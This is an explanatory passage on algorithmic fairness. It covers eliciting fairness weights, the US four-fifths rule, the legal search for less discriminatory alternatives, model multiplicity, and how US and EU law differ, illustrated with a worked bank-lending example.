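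The formula also excludes some common views. It measures only gaps in error rates, so it cannot represent a preference for predictive parity, or for demographic parity when base rates differ. It penalizes a gap between two groups equally whichever group the gap favors, which conflicts with the view of participants in the study by Lima and colleagues who approved of favoring marginalized groups. The procedure also requires people to answer consistently, except when two predictors are almost equally good.

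Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried a simpler version, without groups, on ten people who compared cancer tests. Depending on the person, the recovered weights made a missed cancer about 2 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm. For nine of the ten, the weights predicted more than 85 percent of 15 further choices. None of the ten could state their own ratio with full confidence.

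People with such different weights can still agree on a ranking. In the earlier example of lending and diabetes screening, predictor 1 is better than predictor 2 if a false negative is more than twice as bad as a false positive. Eight of the ten participants had ratios of 6 or more, so they would choose predictor 1. The other two had ratios too close to 2 for the procedure to show which predictor they would prefer.

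### The four-fifths rule

Under US law, a neutral-looking practice has a *disparate impact* if it disproportionately harms a protected group, such as a race or sex. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 include a way to measure this, the *four-fifths rule*, under which a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The table applies this rule to the loan example.

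| | Current model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, orange | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| Acceptance rate, blue | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| Ratio of the rates | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Bank's profit | 12 | 12 | 14 |

Only model A passes. The rule effectively uses demographic parity as the criterion and a ratio as the metric, so meeting predictive parity does not help model B pass.

Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Suppose an employer considers ten people from each of two groups, and everyone has a 50 percent chance of selection. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about 56 percent of the time by chance alone. With 10,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50 and 41 percent would pass, although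 a gap that large is almost certainly not due to chance. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. The federal guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions, partly based on statistical significance.

Members of the public may want a stricter limit than the law sets. Participants in the study by Luo and colleagues could set a limit on how far a model deviated from perfect fairness on each metric they chose. For the most common pairings of a feature with an existing metric, the average limit was between about 3 and 6 percent.

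### Less discriminatory alternatives

Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make a model unlawful. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain that a firm can defend a disparity by showing a business justification, for example that its credit model predicts default reasonably well. The plaintiff can then point to a *less discriminatory alternative*, another procedure that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparity. The court then has to compare the two predictors on both disparity and business performance.

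Model A is a less discriminatory alternative to the bank's current model, because it has the same accuracy and profit and raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.90. Model B also qualifies, because it is more profitable than the current model and raises the ratio to 0.60. But if the bank already used model B, model A would not serve the bank's goals equally well, because profit would fall from 14 to 12. Two banks with the same applicants and the same available models could therefore have different obligations, depending on which model each already uses.

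Less discriminatory alternatives are often available because many models can be about equally accurate while producing different disparities. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of multiplicity, such alternatives exist in nearly all cases, and that firms should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them. Plaintiffs have had little ability to find out whether alternatives exist, and firms little incentive to look. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that having more models to choose from may also oblige developers to explain their choice.

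Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) automate part of this search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Their method searches for the linear model with the smallest disparity, such as the gap in false negative rates, among those whose overall error rates stay within set limits. It can produce a less discriminatory model or certify that no linear model within the limits has less disparity. This could help a plaintiff prove a case or a lender defend one. But the certificate does not cover more complex models, and someone still has to choose the disparity measure and the limits.

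Laufer and colleagues study what such a search can achieve. One problem is that, once the outcomes are known, the bank could raise both the accuracy and the ratio of its current model by refusing one orange applicant who defaulted and accepting one blue applicant who would have repaid. Nobody could have identified those two people in advance, so a fair comparison needs data that nobody used to find the alternative. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the law needs a standard of reasonableness as well as a numerical definition.

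Base rates set another limit. In the loan example, 40 of 60 orange applicants and 20 of 40 blue applicants would repay. Even someone who knew every outcome would have to make at least 7 mistakes to accept both groups at the same rate, so no model with equal rates can be more than 93 percent accurate. Models A and B are only 64 and 68 percent accurate, so this limit doesn't stop the bank from improving on either. Laufer and colleagues also identify computational obstacles to the search, but present evidence that these are weak.

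### How the law varies

When Laufer and colleagues wrote their paper, people could bring disparate-impact claims under federal laws on employment, lending and housing. Several federal and state regulators had also told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Then, in April 2025, an executive order made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority for agencies. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed excluding disparate-impact claims from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law on discrimination in lending.

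Rejected job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. State law can also go further than federal policy. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one.

EU law has a similar concept, *indirect discrimination*, but no general four-fifths rule. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court therefore has more room to decide how large a disparity must be and whether the firm could have used a less harmful method.

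The law also limits how a firm may reduce a disparity. Separate cutoffs for each group can bring a predictor closer to equalized odds, but a firm that uses them in the US risks a claim of *disparate treatment*, intentionally treating people differently because of their group. Lima and colleagues think that an algorithm that favors marginalized groups would probably be illegal in the US, while EU law might allow it in some circumstances. Two banks with identical applicants and goals could therefore have different predictors to choose from if they are in different countries.

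### What the bank still has to decide

An application and its law can settle much of the choice. For a US bank, the law identifies the protected groups, the four-fifths rule provides a measure of disparity, and the profit from the bank's existing model can serve as a performance floor. None of these determines how much profit the bank should give up to reduce the disparity. Replacing model B with model A would cost the bank 14 percent of its profit. The bank should choose model A by this measure if it is willing to lose up to 15 percent, but keep model B if it will accept a loss of only 10 percent.

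A bank that asks people how much profit to give up has to decide whom to ask. Rejected applicants, borrowers, shareholders and the wider public all have a stake in the decision, and they may disagree. The bank also has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose three people think a false negative is 1, 1.5 and 10 times as bad as a false positive. The average ratio is about 4.2, which is above the break-even point of 2 and favors predictor 1. In a vote, predictor 2 would win by two to one, because two of the three ratios are below 2.
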